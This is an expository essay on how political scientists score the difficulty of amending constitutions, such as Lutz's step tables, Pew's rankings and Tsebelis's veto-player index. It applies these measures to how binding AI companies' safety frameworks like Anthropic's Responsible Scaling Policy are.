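# Measuring the rigidity of rules, from constitutional amendment to AI safety frameworks

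## What rigidity means and what an AI safety framework is

The rigidity of a constitution is the difficulty of changing its text. In some countries a simple majority of parliament can rewrite an article. In the United States an amendment needs the approval of two-thirds of both houses of Congress and then three-quarters of the states. Since the 1990s political scientists have tried to measure these differences numerically, to rank countries and test whether a harder procedure leads to fewer changes.

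An AI safety framework is a policy in which a company that builds advanced AI systems sets out which model abilities would be dangerous, what protections they call for, and who in the company decides. Because the company can rewrite the policy, governments, competitors and the public have reason to ask how much it constrains the company. Scholars of constitutions have studied a similar problem for three decades.

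### Amendment clauses and amendments

Nearly every constitution has an amendment clause, which gives some people the right to propose a change and requires others to agree before it takes effect. Albert (2020), in *Constitutional Amendment in Constitutional Democracies*, puts the share at over 96 percent.

The amendment clause usually comes near the end of a constitution, but John Burgess, one of the founders of American political science, called it the most important part and devoted four chapters of an 1890 book to it. Suber (1990), in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment*, quotes his reasoning that a country can repair a mistake anywhere else in its constitution as long as the amendment clause works. If the clause is missing or doesn't fit real conditions, mistakes accumulate until "nothing short of revolution can save the life of the state". Suber also reports that the politician Adlai Stevenson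 believed the Illinois constitution was so hard to amend before 1950 that people had to evade the law to get around its outdated provisions.

Tsebelis (2025), in *Changing the Rules*, agrees with Burgess about the weight of the clause but quotes several scholars who think that political norms and attitudes matter far more than what the clause requires.

For purposes of measurement, an amendment is a change to the words of a text made through the text's own procedure for change, which is how Tsebelis uses the term. This definition includes trivial corrections made through that procedure and excludes court rulings, even those that transform national life. Albert prefers a narrower definition, under which an amendment must leave the constitution coherent with what it was before. Albert calls a change that removes a basic commitment a "dismemberment", even if it passed under the ordinary rules,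 and gives the abolition of slavery in the United States as the leading example.

Albert's distinction is real, but two researchers can easily disagree about which commitments are basic, whereas both can look up whether a vote took place. However, the procedural definition gives minor and major changes equal weight unless someone grades their importance separately, as Tsebelis does. Any count of changes to AI safety frameworks will have the same problem. For example, Anthropic (2026), the company behind the Claude models, lists a May 2025 revision of its framework that altered a single footnote and a February 2026 revision that rewrote the whole document.

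### Four questions about a rule

People who call a rule "rigid" or "firm" may mean any of four things. An invented chess club with thirty members can show the differences. Under its rules, the club room closes at ten in the evening and each member may bring one guest. Any change to the rules needs a two-thirds vote, which is twenty members.

Rigidity, also called "amendment difficulty", is how hard a rule is to change. For example, changing a rule might take twenty votes out of thirty. Anyone can find this requirement in the rulebook, and it holds even if no one ever proposes a change.

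*How often do the members change it?* This depends on what the members want as well as on how many votes they need. Suppose twenty-four members vote in spring to move closing time from ten to eleven, and twenty-two vote in winter to move it back because of the heating bill. The club has amended its rule twice in a year. A second club can change its closing time by a bare majority but hasn't done so in twenty years, because everyone likes it. The first club has the higher amendment rate even though its procedure is harder.

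Informal change happens when a rule's meaning shifts while its words stay the same. For example, if the committee decides that a member's spouse is not a "guest", members may now bring two people, even though nobody voted and the rulebook reads as it did before.

*Do the members obey?* The rule is clear and in force, but the treasurer has a key and ignores it, playing until midnight on Fridays.

The committee and the treasurer both depart from what the rule used to require, and in practice it can be hard to tell the two kinds of departure apart. The committee has a reading of the rule that it would defend in front of the members and apply to all of them, whereas the treasurer has a key but no such reading.

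Constitutions can also change in effect while their text stays the same. *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* reports roughly 12,000 attempts to amend the United States Constitution, of which 27 succeeded, or about one in 440. The text is hard to change and seldom changes. Yet the Supreme Court found a right to abortion in it in *Roe v. Wade* and removed that right in *Dobbs* in 2022, without any change to the wording. Honduras is a more extreme case. Its constitution limited presidents' terms and made the limit unamendable, but the country's constitutional court, under heavy pressure from the president, declared the limit itself unconstitutional. Tsebelis, who describes the case, regards the court's argument as a flimsy pretext.

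Some researchers deliberately merge two of the questions. Tsebelis quotes Marshfield (2018), who holds that the actual amendment rate is a better measure of a constitution's flexibility than its amendment rules, because the rate presumably reflects both the formal barriers and people's attitudes to amending. That is reasonable if the aim is only to describe. But the amendment rate can't then be used to test whether hard procedures slow change, because the same number would measure both the supposed cause and the supposed effect.

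Tsebelis sets aside the question of obedience by restricting the statistical work to democracies, on the ground that constitutions there are respected and the written text is a fair guide to what happens. Restricting the cases this way would not work for AI companies, because there are only a dozen or so frameworks, the oldest dates from 2023, and whether the companies follow them is part of what outsiders want to find out.

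All four questions bear on a broader property, *bindingness*, which is how far a rule holds its author to a course the author would otherwise leave. The ten o'clock rule binds when members want to keep playing but go home anyway, not when everyone is tired by nine. Rigidity contributes to bindingness by making the rule harder to change. But a two-thirds requirement adds little if the club can reinterpret its rules at will or never takes the treasurer's key away.

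### What a safety framework contains

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September, called the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish similar frameworks, and four more have joined since. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with a framework as of December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the documents, lists six signatories of the Seoul agreement that had not yet published one, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

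Most frameworks cover the same few dangers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), these are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and highly autonomous AI systems. A minority add others, such as large-scale unlawful discrimination.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP, 2026) illustrates the parts of an AI safety framework. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4, in effect since July, as current on 2 December 2026. The policy opens with a table of *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which a model needs stronger protections. A model reaches one threshold when it can significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. The table pairs this threshold with *protections*,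 which include automated filters that block dangerous exchanges, access controls for trusted users whom Anthropic exempts from the filters, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the safeguards, and security measures.

The next part is the *decision-makers*. Anthropic's chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether the company's risk assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. They then inform the Board of Directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees separate from the Board. If the case for going ahead is largely that other companies' models already pose similar risks, the Board and the Trust must approve the assessment. The last part is a *clause on changes*, the counterpart of an amendment clause. In the RSP, this clause gives the Board the final say.

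Other companies use a similar scheme with different terms and decision-makers. OpenAI has two thresholds. A model at the "High" threshold needs safeguards before release, and a model at the "Critical" threshold needs them during development. Magic and xAI rely more than the others on scores in standard tests. Cohere's chief scientist makes the final decision on whether a product is safe enough for customers, while at Naver the board or its risk committee makes that decision.

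METR counted the common elements of twelve frameworks before the RSP was rewritten in 2026. All twelve included provisions for updating the framework, nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting a release, and eight had conditions for halting development. More developers had therefore planned for revising their framework than for stopping work under it.

AI safety frameworks are harder to compare with constitutions partly because some of their statements are much more binding than others. Anthropic presents some passages of the RSP as commitments, others as public goals that it describes as "not hard commitments", and others as recommendations for the whole industry that it says it cannot promise to follow alone. Difficulty of change matters only for the statements that promise something, so whoever scores a framework has to identify those first.

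California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Anthropic calls its RSP voluntary, but addresses the law's requirements in separate documents. A company can therefore have two texts on the same subject that bind it to different degrees.

The four questions from the chess club apply to frameworks with little adjustment. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the RSP and reported several lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, which is a small failure of obedience. It had also replaced some test tasks specified in the policy without amending the policy, and it conceded that the text could be read as requiring an amendment, which makes this a dispute about meaning. It then changed the text, lengthening the interval to six months and removing the ambiguity. To judge how hard the policy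 was to change, one would also have to know who had to agree to the changes.

### Why outsiders want a measure

A framework matters most to outsiders when the company would rather not follow it. Suppose a rival is about to release a stronger model and the protections that the framework requires are months from ready. If the company can simply delete the requirement without consequences, the requirement gave outsiders very little assurance, because it described only what the company meant to do for as long as that suited it. Outsiders can learn from a promise how the company will act in hard cases only if withdrawing it is difficult or damaging, for example because it requires a vote that the managers might lose, or would bring public embarrassment or a legal penalty.

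Developers face the same difficulty with one another. Anthropic argues in the RSP that if one company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It therefore makes some of its promises conditional. Once its models pass a high threshold of ability, if it has strong evidence that all competitors with similar models can make a good case that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match their precautions and delay its own work if necessary. A competitor's framework is weak evidence of this if the competitor can abandon it at short notice.

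Rigidity is also only worth measuring where the text is definite enough to hold someone to, because a company loses little by making a vague commitment hard to amend. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed twelve companies' documents, found commitments so vague that it is difficult to predict what a company will decide or to tell afterwards whether it kept them.

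A high score also doesn't mean that a rule is good. Albert recalls an amendment that both houses of Congress approved on the eve of the American Civil War, with Abraham Lincoln's support. It would have forbidden any later amendment that gave Congress the power to abolish slavery in the states. Three states had ratified it before the war interrupted the process. If it had been fully ratified, it would have ranked near the top of any scale of rigidity.

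The rules in safety frameworks can also be mistaken, and the technology they cover changes from month to month. Anthropic has stopped listing specific controls for future models because it found such lists "overly rigid". That may be a sensible lesson from experience or a convenient way out of a demanding promise. Telling which requires examining the controls and the risks, which a rigidity score does not measure.

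## Scoring amendment procedures by adding points for each step

Researchers usually measure how difficult a constitution is to amend by listing each step that a proposal must pass under the amendment clause, looking up the points for each step in a fixed table, and adding them. A higher total means a more rigid constitution. Because the method uses only the text, a researcher can apply it to a country without knowing anything about its politics.

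### Lutz's table of steps

The political scientist Donald Lutz built the best-known table. *Toward a Theory of Constitutional Amendment* (Lutz 1994) examined every amendment to the constitutions of the fifty American states since 1776 and checked the patterns against 32 national constitutions. Lutz wanted an equation to predict a constitution's amendment rate from its length in words and the difficulty of its amendment procedure, so he needed a way to measure that difficulty.

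In *The Difficulty of Constitutional Amendment in Canada*, Albert (2015) goes through a later version of the table, which has 68 possible steps. Some steps concern who may start an amendment, and others concern who must approve it. The following are some of the values that Albert and the Pew Research Center, an American research organisation, report or calculate from the table.

| Step | Points |
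|---|---|
| Simple majority in a single-chamber legislature | 0.50 |
| Majority of all members, present or not, in a single chamber | 0.65 |
| Simple majority in both chambers | 1.00 |
| Three-fifths majority in both chambers | 1.25 |
| Simple majority in a referendum | 1.50 |
| Two-thirds majority in both chambers | 1.60 |
| Approval by three-quarters of the states | 3.50 |
| Approval by all the states | 4.00 |

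Japan requires a two-thirds vote in each chamber and then a majority in a referendum, so its score is 1.60 + 1.50 = 3.10. If Japan lowered the parliamentary requirement to three-fifths, the score would be 1.25 + 1.50 = 2.75. If it kept the two-thirds and abolished the referendum, the score would be 1.60. The United States gets 1.60 for Congress and 3.50 for the states, and its total of 5.10 is the highest in Lutz's ranking. Switzerland and Venezuela follow with 4.75, then Australia with 4.65. New Zealand, where a simple majority in the only chamber is enough, comes last with 0.50.

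One entry in the table, ratification by three-quarters of the states, accounts for more than two-thirds of the American total. If Lutz had valued it at 2.50 and changed nothing else, the United States would have scored 4.10 and dropped below Switzerland, Venezuela and Australia.

Adding points for each step works if the steps are independent and the points behave like logarithms of the probabilities of passing them. Suppose a proposal has a 1/2 chance of passing each of two chambers and a 1/4 chance of approval by the states. If the three results are independent, its chance of passing all of them is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/4, or 1/16. If each halving of the chance counts as one point, the steps are worth 1, 1 and 2 points. Their sum, 4, corresponds to four halvings, which is again 1/16.

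The second condition often fails. When one party controls both chambers, a proposal that has passed the first will usually pass the second. The second chamber then adds little difficulty, but Lutz's table still gives it full weight.

### Where the weights come from

*Constitutional Amendment Rules* (Dixon and Holden, 2011) describes Lutz's values as assumptions, such as the assumption that approval by two houses is twice as hard as approval by one. Lutz assigns a simple majority 0.50 in one chamber and 1.00 in two. Portugal, where two-thirds of a single chamber can amend the constitution, scores 0.80, half the 1.60 for two-thirds of both chambers.

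Weights that a researcher assumes can be criticized as arbitrary, but weights estimated from data can be circular. If the points for a referendum reflected how rarely amendments pass where one is required, the index would partly share the circularity of a rigidity measure based on the amendment rate itself. This would be a serious problem for Lutz, who started from the amendment records of the American states and wanted to explain amendment rates. Testing the index on national constitutions gives some protection, because weights fitted to the states might not fit Japan or Switzerland. On Dixon and Holden's account, arbitrariness is the larger problem.

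Another index is circular by design because its rigidity score is based on a regression that predicts the amendment rate from procedural and social factors. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, who run the Comparative Constitutions Project, a database of constitutional texts, created it in 2009.

Dixon and Holden tried to avoid numerical weights by ranking the amendment procedures of American states from 1 to 20, first by the rule for amendments that voters propose by petition, then by the majority needed in the legislature, and last by the majority needed in a referendum. This way, nobody has to decide whether one step is twice as hard as another. But the ranking rests on the strong assumption that no difference in the legislative majority, however large, can outweigh a difference in the petition rule.

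Some of Lutz's entries also represent different levels of difficulty in different countries. The table's highest class of difficulty includes a requirement that more than 500,000 voters sign a petition before an amendment can begin. That is about one in 700 people in the United States, but several times the population of Micronesia.

### Pew's scores for 101 constitutions

Pew Research Center (2026) applied Lutz's table to 101 of the 106 countries and territories that it classifies as democracies. The other five have no single constitutional document. According to its *Methodology*, Pew first considered dividing the number of amendments by the constitution's age, but decided against it because some countries revise the whole document periodically and because a single amendment can make many changes.

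The United States again scores 5.10, but it comes second to the Federated States of Micronesia, in the Pacific, which scores 6.00. An amendment there needs two separate two-thirds votes in a fourteen-member legislature, the president's approval, and then the approval of three-quarters of the voters in at least three of the four states. Switzerland scores 4.75, Australia 4.65 and Palau 4.50. All five countries require approval at both the national and the state level.

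Malta and Slovakia have the lowest score, 0.65. The table separates countries poorly at this end, where legislatures can often amend the constitution much as they pass ordinary laws, but with a larger majority. In Pew Research Center's *Hardest and easiest national constitutions to amend*, 23 countries, including Hungary, Norway and Sri Lanka, share a score of 0.80.

Some constitutions contain steps that Lutz had not listed, and Pew gave each of these the points of the closest step he had listed. In Australia, a majority of the full membership of just one of the two chambers can in practice start an amendment. Pew scored this at 0.65, as if Australia had only one chamber. Scoring an AI developer's safety framework this way would require many more such analogies, because Lutz drew up the table for governments and it has no entry for a company's board of directors.

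### Other ways of awarding points

Other researchers count different steps and weight them differently. The political scientist Arend Lijphart looked mainly at the size of the majority required. His scheme, as Albert summarises it, gives 1 point to constitutions that an ordinary majority can amend, 2 to those that need something between an ordinary majority and two-thirds, 3 to those that need two-thirds or its equivalent, and 4 to those that need more. Of 36 democracies, five score 4: Australia, Canada, Japan, Switzerland and the United States. Germany scores 3.5.

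In 2004 the economist Rafael La Porta and colleagues used a list of seven requirements, each worth one point. A constitution gets a point if an amendment needs a majority of the legislature, the approval of the head of state, or a referendum. It gets a further point for each of four other requirements:

- more than 66 percent of the votes in the legislature
- approval by both houses
- approval by two successive legislatures
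- approval by a majority of the state legislatures

By this list the United States and Japan both get 4 points. Each gets three of them for a legislative vote, a supermajority and two houses. The fourth is for the states' approval in the United States and for the referendum in Japan. Lutz gives 3.50 points for the states' approval and 1.50 for the referendum, so the two countries are 2.00 points apart on Lutz's scale.

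A 2002 conference paper by Dag Anckar and Lauri Karvonen concentrated on which political actors take part. *Hur kan konstitutionell rigiditet mätas?* (Swedish for "How can constitutional rigidity be measured?"; Anckar 2013) set out a full scheme and gave reasons for the weights. An ordinary majority in parliament gets no points, because the country's other laws also need one. A majority of three-fifths or two-thirds gets 2 points, and anything above two-thirds gets 3. The second increase is smaller because Anckar considers the step from an ordinary to a special majority more important. A referendum adds 2 points, or 3 if it needs more than a simple majority. A second vote after a real delay, such as an intervening election, adds 1 point, but a second reading soon after the first adds nothing.

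Anckar concedes that any such scale must tolerate some arbitrariness, but this one is also ambiguous. Trinidad and Tobago requires a three-quarters majority in one house and a two-thirds majority in the other. Anckar's worked example counts only the stricter majority and gives 3.5 points, while the accompanying table of weights counts both, which would give 5.5.

Lorenz (2005) combined the size of the majority with the number of bodies that vote. Lorenz also gave half weight to votes that only start the process, reasoning that a majority for a draft is easier to find, and Anckar adopted the same rule. In Argentina, where two-thirds of Congress must call a convention before the constitution can change, the vote in Congress therefore earns 1 point instead of 2. Belgium leads Lorenz's ranking of 39 democracies with 9.5, followed by the United States with 9.0. Rasch and Congleton (2006) built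 separate indices, one for the degree of consensus required and one for the number of bodies in central government that must agree.

These schemes rate even common steps differently. Lutz classes a required election between two legislative votes at the lowest level of difficulty. La Porta and colleagues give approval by two successive legislatures as many points as a referendum, while Anckar gives the delay half as many points as a referendum.

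### Several procedures in one constitution

Many constitutions allow more than one route to an amendment. Pew scored every route and used the lowest total, but acknowledged that the easiest route on paper may not be the one politicians usually take. Anckar scores the strictest route, unless it covers only a single issue. In Benin, an amendment needs three-quarters of parliament and a referendum, but parliament can skip the referendum if four-fifths of its members agree. Anckar scores the first route, which is worth 5 points, while the second would be worth 3.

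The choice can change a country's score considerably. In France, the president can avoid a referendum by sending the amendment back to parliament, where it then needs three-fifths of the votes. Pew gives France 0.90, less than a referendum alone would add. Spain scores 3.60 in Lutz's ranking and 1.25 in Pew's. Pew's figure is the score for a constitution that requires only three-fifths majorities in both chambers, but Spain protects some provisions with a harder procedure.

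Lutz also left out routes that nobody had used. The American constitution allows two-thirds of the states to call for a convention, which would propose amendments for the states to ratify. Albert calculates that this route would score 6.50. Lutz kept the lower figure of 5.10 "unless or until" someone uses the harder procedure. Albert objects that people may have avoided the convention because it looks difficult.

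A different problem arises when a constitution uses different procedures for different subjects. Canada has five procedures. Albert calculates that the general one, which requires both houses of Parliament and two-thirds of the provinces with at least half the population, would score 4.50 on Lutz's scale. Changes to the monarchy or the composition of the Supreme Court need the consent of every province and would score 5.00, just below the United States. Parliament can change some matters of federal government alone, which would score 1.00. Canada could therefore rank near the top or near the bottom, depending on which procedure is scored. Of its eleven amendments between 1982 and 2015, one used the general procedure and none used the unanimous one. Seven needed Parliament and the provinces directly affected, and Parliament made the other three alone.

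An average of the five scores would not describe any of these procedures. Scoring each one separately and stating what it covers would be more informative, but would give up the single ranking that makes an index attractive. Canadian politicians may also disagree about which procedure a reform requires, and the uncertainty may discourage them from attempting it. Separate scores would still miss this difficulty, which Albert thinks is impossible to quantify.

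### The same rule in different places

Most of these tables give a two-thirds requirement the same points whatever the legislature's size. Dixon and Holden use coin tosses to show why size might matter. If every member decides by tossing a fair coin, a body of six reaches two-thirds in favour 34 percent of the time, a body of twelve 19 percent, a body of twenty-four 8 percent, and a body of a hundred less than 1 percent. The share of heads tends to be closer to half in larger groups, so a two-thirds majority is less likely to occur by chance. By the same reasoning, Micronesia's legislature of fourteen, which needs ten votes, would approve a proposal about 9 percent of the time, and the American House of Representatives, with 435 members, almost never would.

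The coin-toss argument is much weaker where legislators vote with their parties, because a chamber of 435 may then behave like a body with two members. It applies better to the American states, which decide separately. Three-quarters of the states meant ten out of thirteen in 1789 and means thirty-eight out of fifty now. *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* quotes Dixon's calculation that a requirement of about 62 percent, or thirty-one states, would be as hard to meet today as three-quarters was then. Lutz's table gives the three-quarters requirement 3.50 points whether there are thirteen states or fifty.

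Party politics also affects how hard a constitution is to amend. The same essay notes that Americans amended theirs four times in less than a decade early in the twentieth century, and that some observers then worried it had become too easy to change. The procedure, and therefore its score, was the same then as it is now. The essay concludes that looking only at the text is too narrow a way to judge difficulty.

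Anckar considers and rejects a similar objection, that a two-thirds majority should earn fewer points where the electoral system produces few parties, because it is probably easier to reach there. If the score included party systems, nobody could use it to study how party systems and amendment rules affect each other. This is a good reason for a researcher comparing many countries to leave politics out of the index, but someone who wants to know whether a particular amendment can pass has to take politics into account.

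### How well the indices agree

The indices rank countries differently, which suggests that they do not all measure the same property. They agree to some extent on the extremes, since the United States is always at or near the top. But Switzerland is well above Japan on Lutz's scale, below it on Lorenz's (7.0 against 8.0) and level with it on Lijphart's. Pew ranks Micronesia's constitution as the hardest to amend, but Anckar's basic table gives it 3 points out of a possible 6, as many as Mauritius gets for a parliamentary vote alone. Pew counts the legislature's votes and the president's approval as steps, whereas Anckar treats amendment as a decision that voters make without the legislature.

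Lorenz tested four of the indices and reported "strikingly different results". Ginsburg and Melton (2014), in *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?*, calculated the correlations between the indices. Only three pairs had a correlation above 0.5, the level at which one index accounts for a quarter of the variation in the other: Anckar and Karvonen with Lijphart, Lijphart with Lorenz, and Lorenz with Lutz. Lorenz's index and that of the Comparative Constitutions Project had a negative correlation, so countries that were rigid on one tended to be flexible on the other, probably because the project's index uses social and economic factors.

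The purely procedural indices disagree partly because a country can protect its constitution either by requiring a larger majority or by requiring more bodies to agree. Countries often use one in place of the other, so two-chamber legislatures tend to require smaller majorities than single-chamber ones. Single-chamber countries therefore rank as more rigid on an index that emphasises majorities than on one that emphasises the number of bodies. Tsebelis's index, which starts from who can block a change, is an attempt to account for both.

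### Adding limits on what may be amended

Some constitutions forbid certain amendments, and none of the tables above gives points for this. Pew gives Portugal a score of 0.80, near the bottom, yet the country's constitution contains the longest list of unamendable principles in the world. Garoupa and Botelho (2021), in *Measuring Procedural and Substantial Amendment Rules*, tried to measure such limits alongside procedure in 37 countries, the 28 then in the European Union and nine nearby.

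Garoupa and Botelho asked eight yes-or-no questions about each country's amendment procedure, such as whether it requires a supermajority, a referendum, a set timetable or review by the constitutional court. Eight more questions covered limits on the content of amendments, such as whether the constitution explicitly protects its form of government or individual rights, and whether courts recognise unwritten limits. Garoupa and Botelho then combined the answers using factor analysis, a statistical technique that condenses many variables into one based on how they vary across countries. The weights come from the data, so researchers do not have to decide how many points to give a referendum.

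Germany and Cyprus scored highest on both procedure and content, and Denmark scored lowest on procedure. The two indicators had a correlation of 0.45. If countries used unamendable clauses to make up for easy procedures, the correlation should have been negative, so Garoupa and Botelho found no support for that idea.

Weights derived from data don't necessarily measure difficulty better. Denmark is tied with Japan and Australia near the top of Lorenz's ranking. Anckar notes that Denmark's parliament must approve an amendment twice, with an election in between. A requirement for new elections hardly affected Garoupa and Botelho's procedural indicator, because very few of the 37 countries have one. Factor analysis gives little weight to a rule that seldom varies, even if the rule is very hard to satisfy.

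The choice of variables matters as much as the technique. Garoupa and Botelho applied factor analysis to Ginsburg and Melton's data, which record how many actors can propose an amendment, how many must approve it and who decides last. The resulting index had no correlation with Garoupa and Botelho's own procedural indicator. Romania was among the most rigid countries on one and among the least rigid on the other. When they divided the 37 countries into high and low rigidity, the new index and their combined measure of procedure and content classified 26 countries differently.

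Unwritten limits are the hardest to score. Slovakia shares the lowest score in Pew's ranking and is also in Garoupa and Botelho's lowest group for limits on content because its constitution names no unamendable principles. But its constitutional court has struck down an amendment for violating principles that the judges found implicit in the text, which Garoupa and Botelho describe as the first such decision in Europe. Implicit limits barely affected the index because so few countries in their sample had them.

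## Scoring amendment procedures by who can block a change

Lutz's table gives a second chamber the same points whether its members always oppose the first chamber or always agree with it. Tsebelis starts with the people and bodies that can block a change, and considers what they want.

### Veto players and the core

*Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) defines a *veto player* as a person or body that must agree before a change can happen. An ordinary law in Greece needs only parliament's agreement. In the United States, it needs the agreement of the House, the Senate and the president, unless two-thirds of each house vote to override the president. Constitutional amendment clauses usually require more veto players to agree, or set stricter conditions for their agreement.

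How much the list prevents depends on what the veto players want. The *core* is the set of existing arrangements that nobody can change, given the amendment rules and what those players want. The term comes from cooperative game theory, which assumes that players can make binding agreements, so the analysis covers only which changes enough players would accept and leaves out tactics. Some legal scholars use "core" for the provisions that a constitution makes unamendable. Tsebelis's core may include a provision that has no special protection, because nobody can find the votes to change it, and that provision may leave the core after the next election.

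Suppose a country's constitution fixes the length of the president's term, and the lower house, the senate and the president must all agree to any amendment. The lower house wants a term of four years, the senate five and the president seven. Each prefers a term closer to its ideal.

```
Years     3     4     5     6     7     8
                |     |           |
              House Senate    President
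                |------ core -----|
```

If the term is now six years, the president will block any cut and the other two will block any increase. The same deadlock holds for any term from four to seven years. An eight-year term could be cut, since all three would rather have seven.

If only the lower house and the senate had to agree, the core would run from four to five years, so the president's veto adds two years to it. The size of the required majority also matters. If any two of the three could amend the term, only a five-year term would be safe, because two of them would want to move any other term closer to five. Wider disagreement enlarges the core even when the rule stays the same. If all three had to agree and the president came to want nine years, the core would run from four to nine.

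*An Institutional Approach to Constitutional Rigidity*, a chapter of Tsebelis's 2025 book, applies the same reasoning to seven legislators spaced evenly along a line. The core runs from the third legislator to the fifth if an amendment needs five votes, and from the second to the sixth if it needs six. The chapter then describes a huge swing to the right that leaves three legislators further right than anyone stood before, while the first two don't move. Under the six-vote rule, no part of the old core becomes open to change, because the second legislator's vote is still necessary. Under the five-vote rule, the constitution can shift only as far as the third legislator has moved. A country's opinions can therefore change a great deal without producing an amendment.

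The players can change a provision outside the core, but they may never do so. Tsebelis therefore expects rigid constitutions to have few amendments and flexible ones to have anywhere from few to many.

The core is less useful when voters decide several issues at once by simple majority, as in a referendum. Whatever combination is in place, some majority will usually prefer another, so the core is usually empty. For these cases Tsebelis uses the *win-set*, the set of alternatives that could defeat the existing arrangement. In the example, a six-year term has an empty win-set, while an eight-year term could lose to anything between six and eight years. Whatever the players prefer, adding a requirement never enlarges the win-set, and adding an alternative procedure never shrinks it.

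An alternative procedure can shrink the core considerably. Suppose the two chambers could hold a referendum instead of getting the president's consent, and the median voter wanted a three-year term. The referendum route alone would protect terms of three to five years, and the presidential route protects terms of four to seven. A term is safe only if both routes protect it, so the core shrinks to terms of four to five years.

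### When a veto player adds nothing

In the original example, the core would still run from four to seven years without the senate's veto. The senate's position lies between those of the other two veto players, so it will accept any change that both of them want. Tsebelis calls such a veto player "absorbed". The simplest case is a veto player that always wants what another one wants, such as a second chamber in which the same disciplined party has the majority.

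The result also holds when there are several issues. On a map that places each player at its preferred combination of policies, a line separates the points closer to a proposal from the points closer to the existing arrangement. If all the other players prefer the proposal, they are on its side of the line, so anyone located among them must be on that side too.

Government decrees in France need the president's signature, which is a formality when the president and the parliamentary majority belong to the same camp. An election that puts them in opposing camps can turn the signature into a veto. When President François Mitterrand, a socialist, faced a right-wing majority, he refused to sign its decrees, and the majority had to pass the same measures as ordinary laws, which he could not veto. The rules were the same in both situations, so a score based only on the rules would not distinguish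 them.

### From the core to a number

Calculating a country's core requires knowing what every veto player wants on the subject of the amendment. Tsebelis (2021) sees no way to establish this in advance for many countries, because preferences differ from issue to issue and change over time. *Constitutional Rigidity Matters* therefore leaves preferences out and adds up the share of the vote that an amendment needs in each elected body. A simple majority counts as 0.5 and a two-thirds majority as 0.667. A referendum adds 0.5, as does the consent of an elected president. If two successive parliaments must approve, with an election in between, both votes count.

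A second chamber counts only to the extent that its party composition differs from that of the first. If parties 1 to *n* hold shares *x*₁ to *x*ₙ of the seats in the lower house and *y*₁ to *y*ₙ in the upper house, the distance between the chambers is

*d* = √[(*x*₁ − *y*₁)² + (*x*₂ − *y*₂)² + … + (*x*ₙ − *y*ₙ)²]

When both chambers need the same majority, together they contribute that threshold multiplied by 1 + *d*. For example, if two parties split one chamber 60 to 40 and the other 50 to 50, the distance *d* is √(0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.14. A two-thirds rule in both chambers then contributes 2/3 × 1.14, or 0.76. Chambers with identical compositions count as one, which is a rough version of the absorption rule. Tsebelis also tried counting every two-chamber legislature as one and a half chambers, and the results were almost the same.

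Minor provisions change the score by 0.01. Tsebelis adds this amount for a quorum, a second vote by the same parliament or a waiting period, and subtracts it if the constitution offers an alternative procedure.

In Greece, two successive parliaments must approve an amendment, one by a three-fifths majority and the other by a simple majority, so the basic score is 3/5 + 1/2 = 1.10. Tsebelis adds 0.01 because the first parliament must vote twice and subtracts 0.01 because the three-fifths majority can come in either parliament, which leaves the score at 1.10.

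Germany requires a two-thirds majority in both chambers. The distance between the chambers was 0.281 at the end of 2013, the date Tsebelis used for all countries. Together they contribute 2/3 × 1.281 = 0.854. Requiring two-thirds of all members, not just those present, adds 0.01, for a total of 0.864.

Tsebelis publishes the calculation for every country, so other researchers can change the assumptions. The table shows some of the results.

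| Country | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Portugal | 2/3 + 0.01 | 0.677 |
| Germany | 2/3 × 1.281 + 0.01 | 0.864 |
| Switzerland | 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Greece | 0.5 + 3/5 + 0.01 − 0.01 | 1.10 |
| Mexico | 2/3 × 1.083 + 0.5 − 0.01 | 1.212 |
| United States | 2/3 × 1.123 + 3/4 − 0.01 | 1.489 |
| Denmark | 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.01 | 1.51 |

The 2021 index covers 94 democracies. Scores run from 0.5 to 1.51, with a mean of 0.88 and a standard deviation of 0.27, so adding a referendum raises a country's score by nearly two standard deviations. The 2025 book uses a slightly lower threshold for democracy, which extends the index to 103 countries, with a mean of 0.89 and a standard deviation of 0.29. The book's text gives the highest score as 1.85, but the highest in its appendix is Denmark's 1.51.

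### What the simplifications cost

*An Institutional Approach to Constitutional Rigidity* calls the decision to leave out preferences "significant and unfortunate". A score built from the written thresholds misses shifts in party control, as Mexico shows. An amendment there needs two-thirds of Congress and a majority of the state legislatures, and the country's score of 1.212 is more than one standard deviation above the mean. Yet Velasco-Rivera, in *The Politics of Constitutional Rigidity*, counts its constitution among the most amended in the world. Before 1994 a single party, the PRI, had the required majorities and could change the text at will. According to Saavedra Herrera (2026), in *Bargaining Among Partners*, the opposition lost its veto in the 2024 elections, and the main constraints on reform now come from within the governing coalition.

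In *Consensus or Deadlock at the Last Gate*, Mussel counts veto players by combining the decision rule with the party system. Countries with more veto players by this count are less likely to amend their constitutions in a given legislative period, even after Mussel controls for the amendment rule. Tsebelis is sceptical of simply counting parties, because Mexican parties have at times signed pacts and voted as one.

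The index reflects party politics only through the distance between chambers, which depends on seat shares alone. A seat that passes from one party to its closest ally therefore changes the distance as much as one that passes to its strongest opponent. The index also has no absorption rule for voters. If the electorate's position lies between those of the two chambers, it will approve whatever they both approve, but Tsebelis concedes that the referendum still adds its full 0.5.

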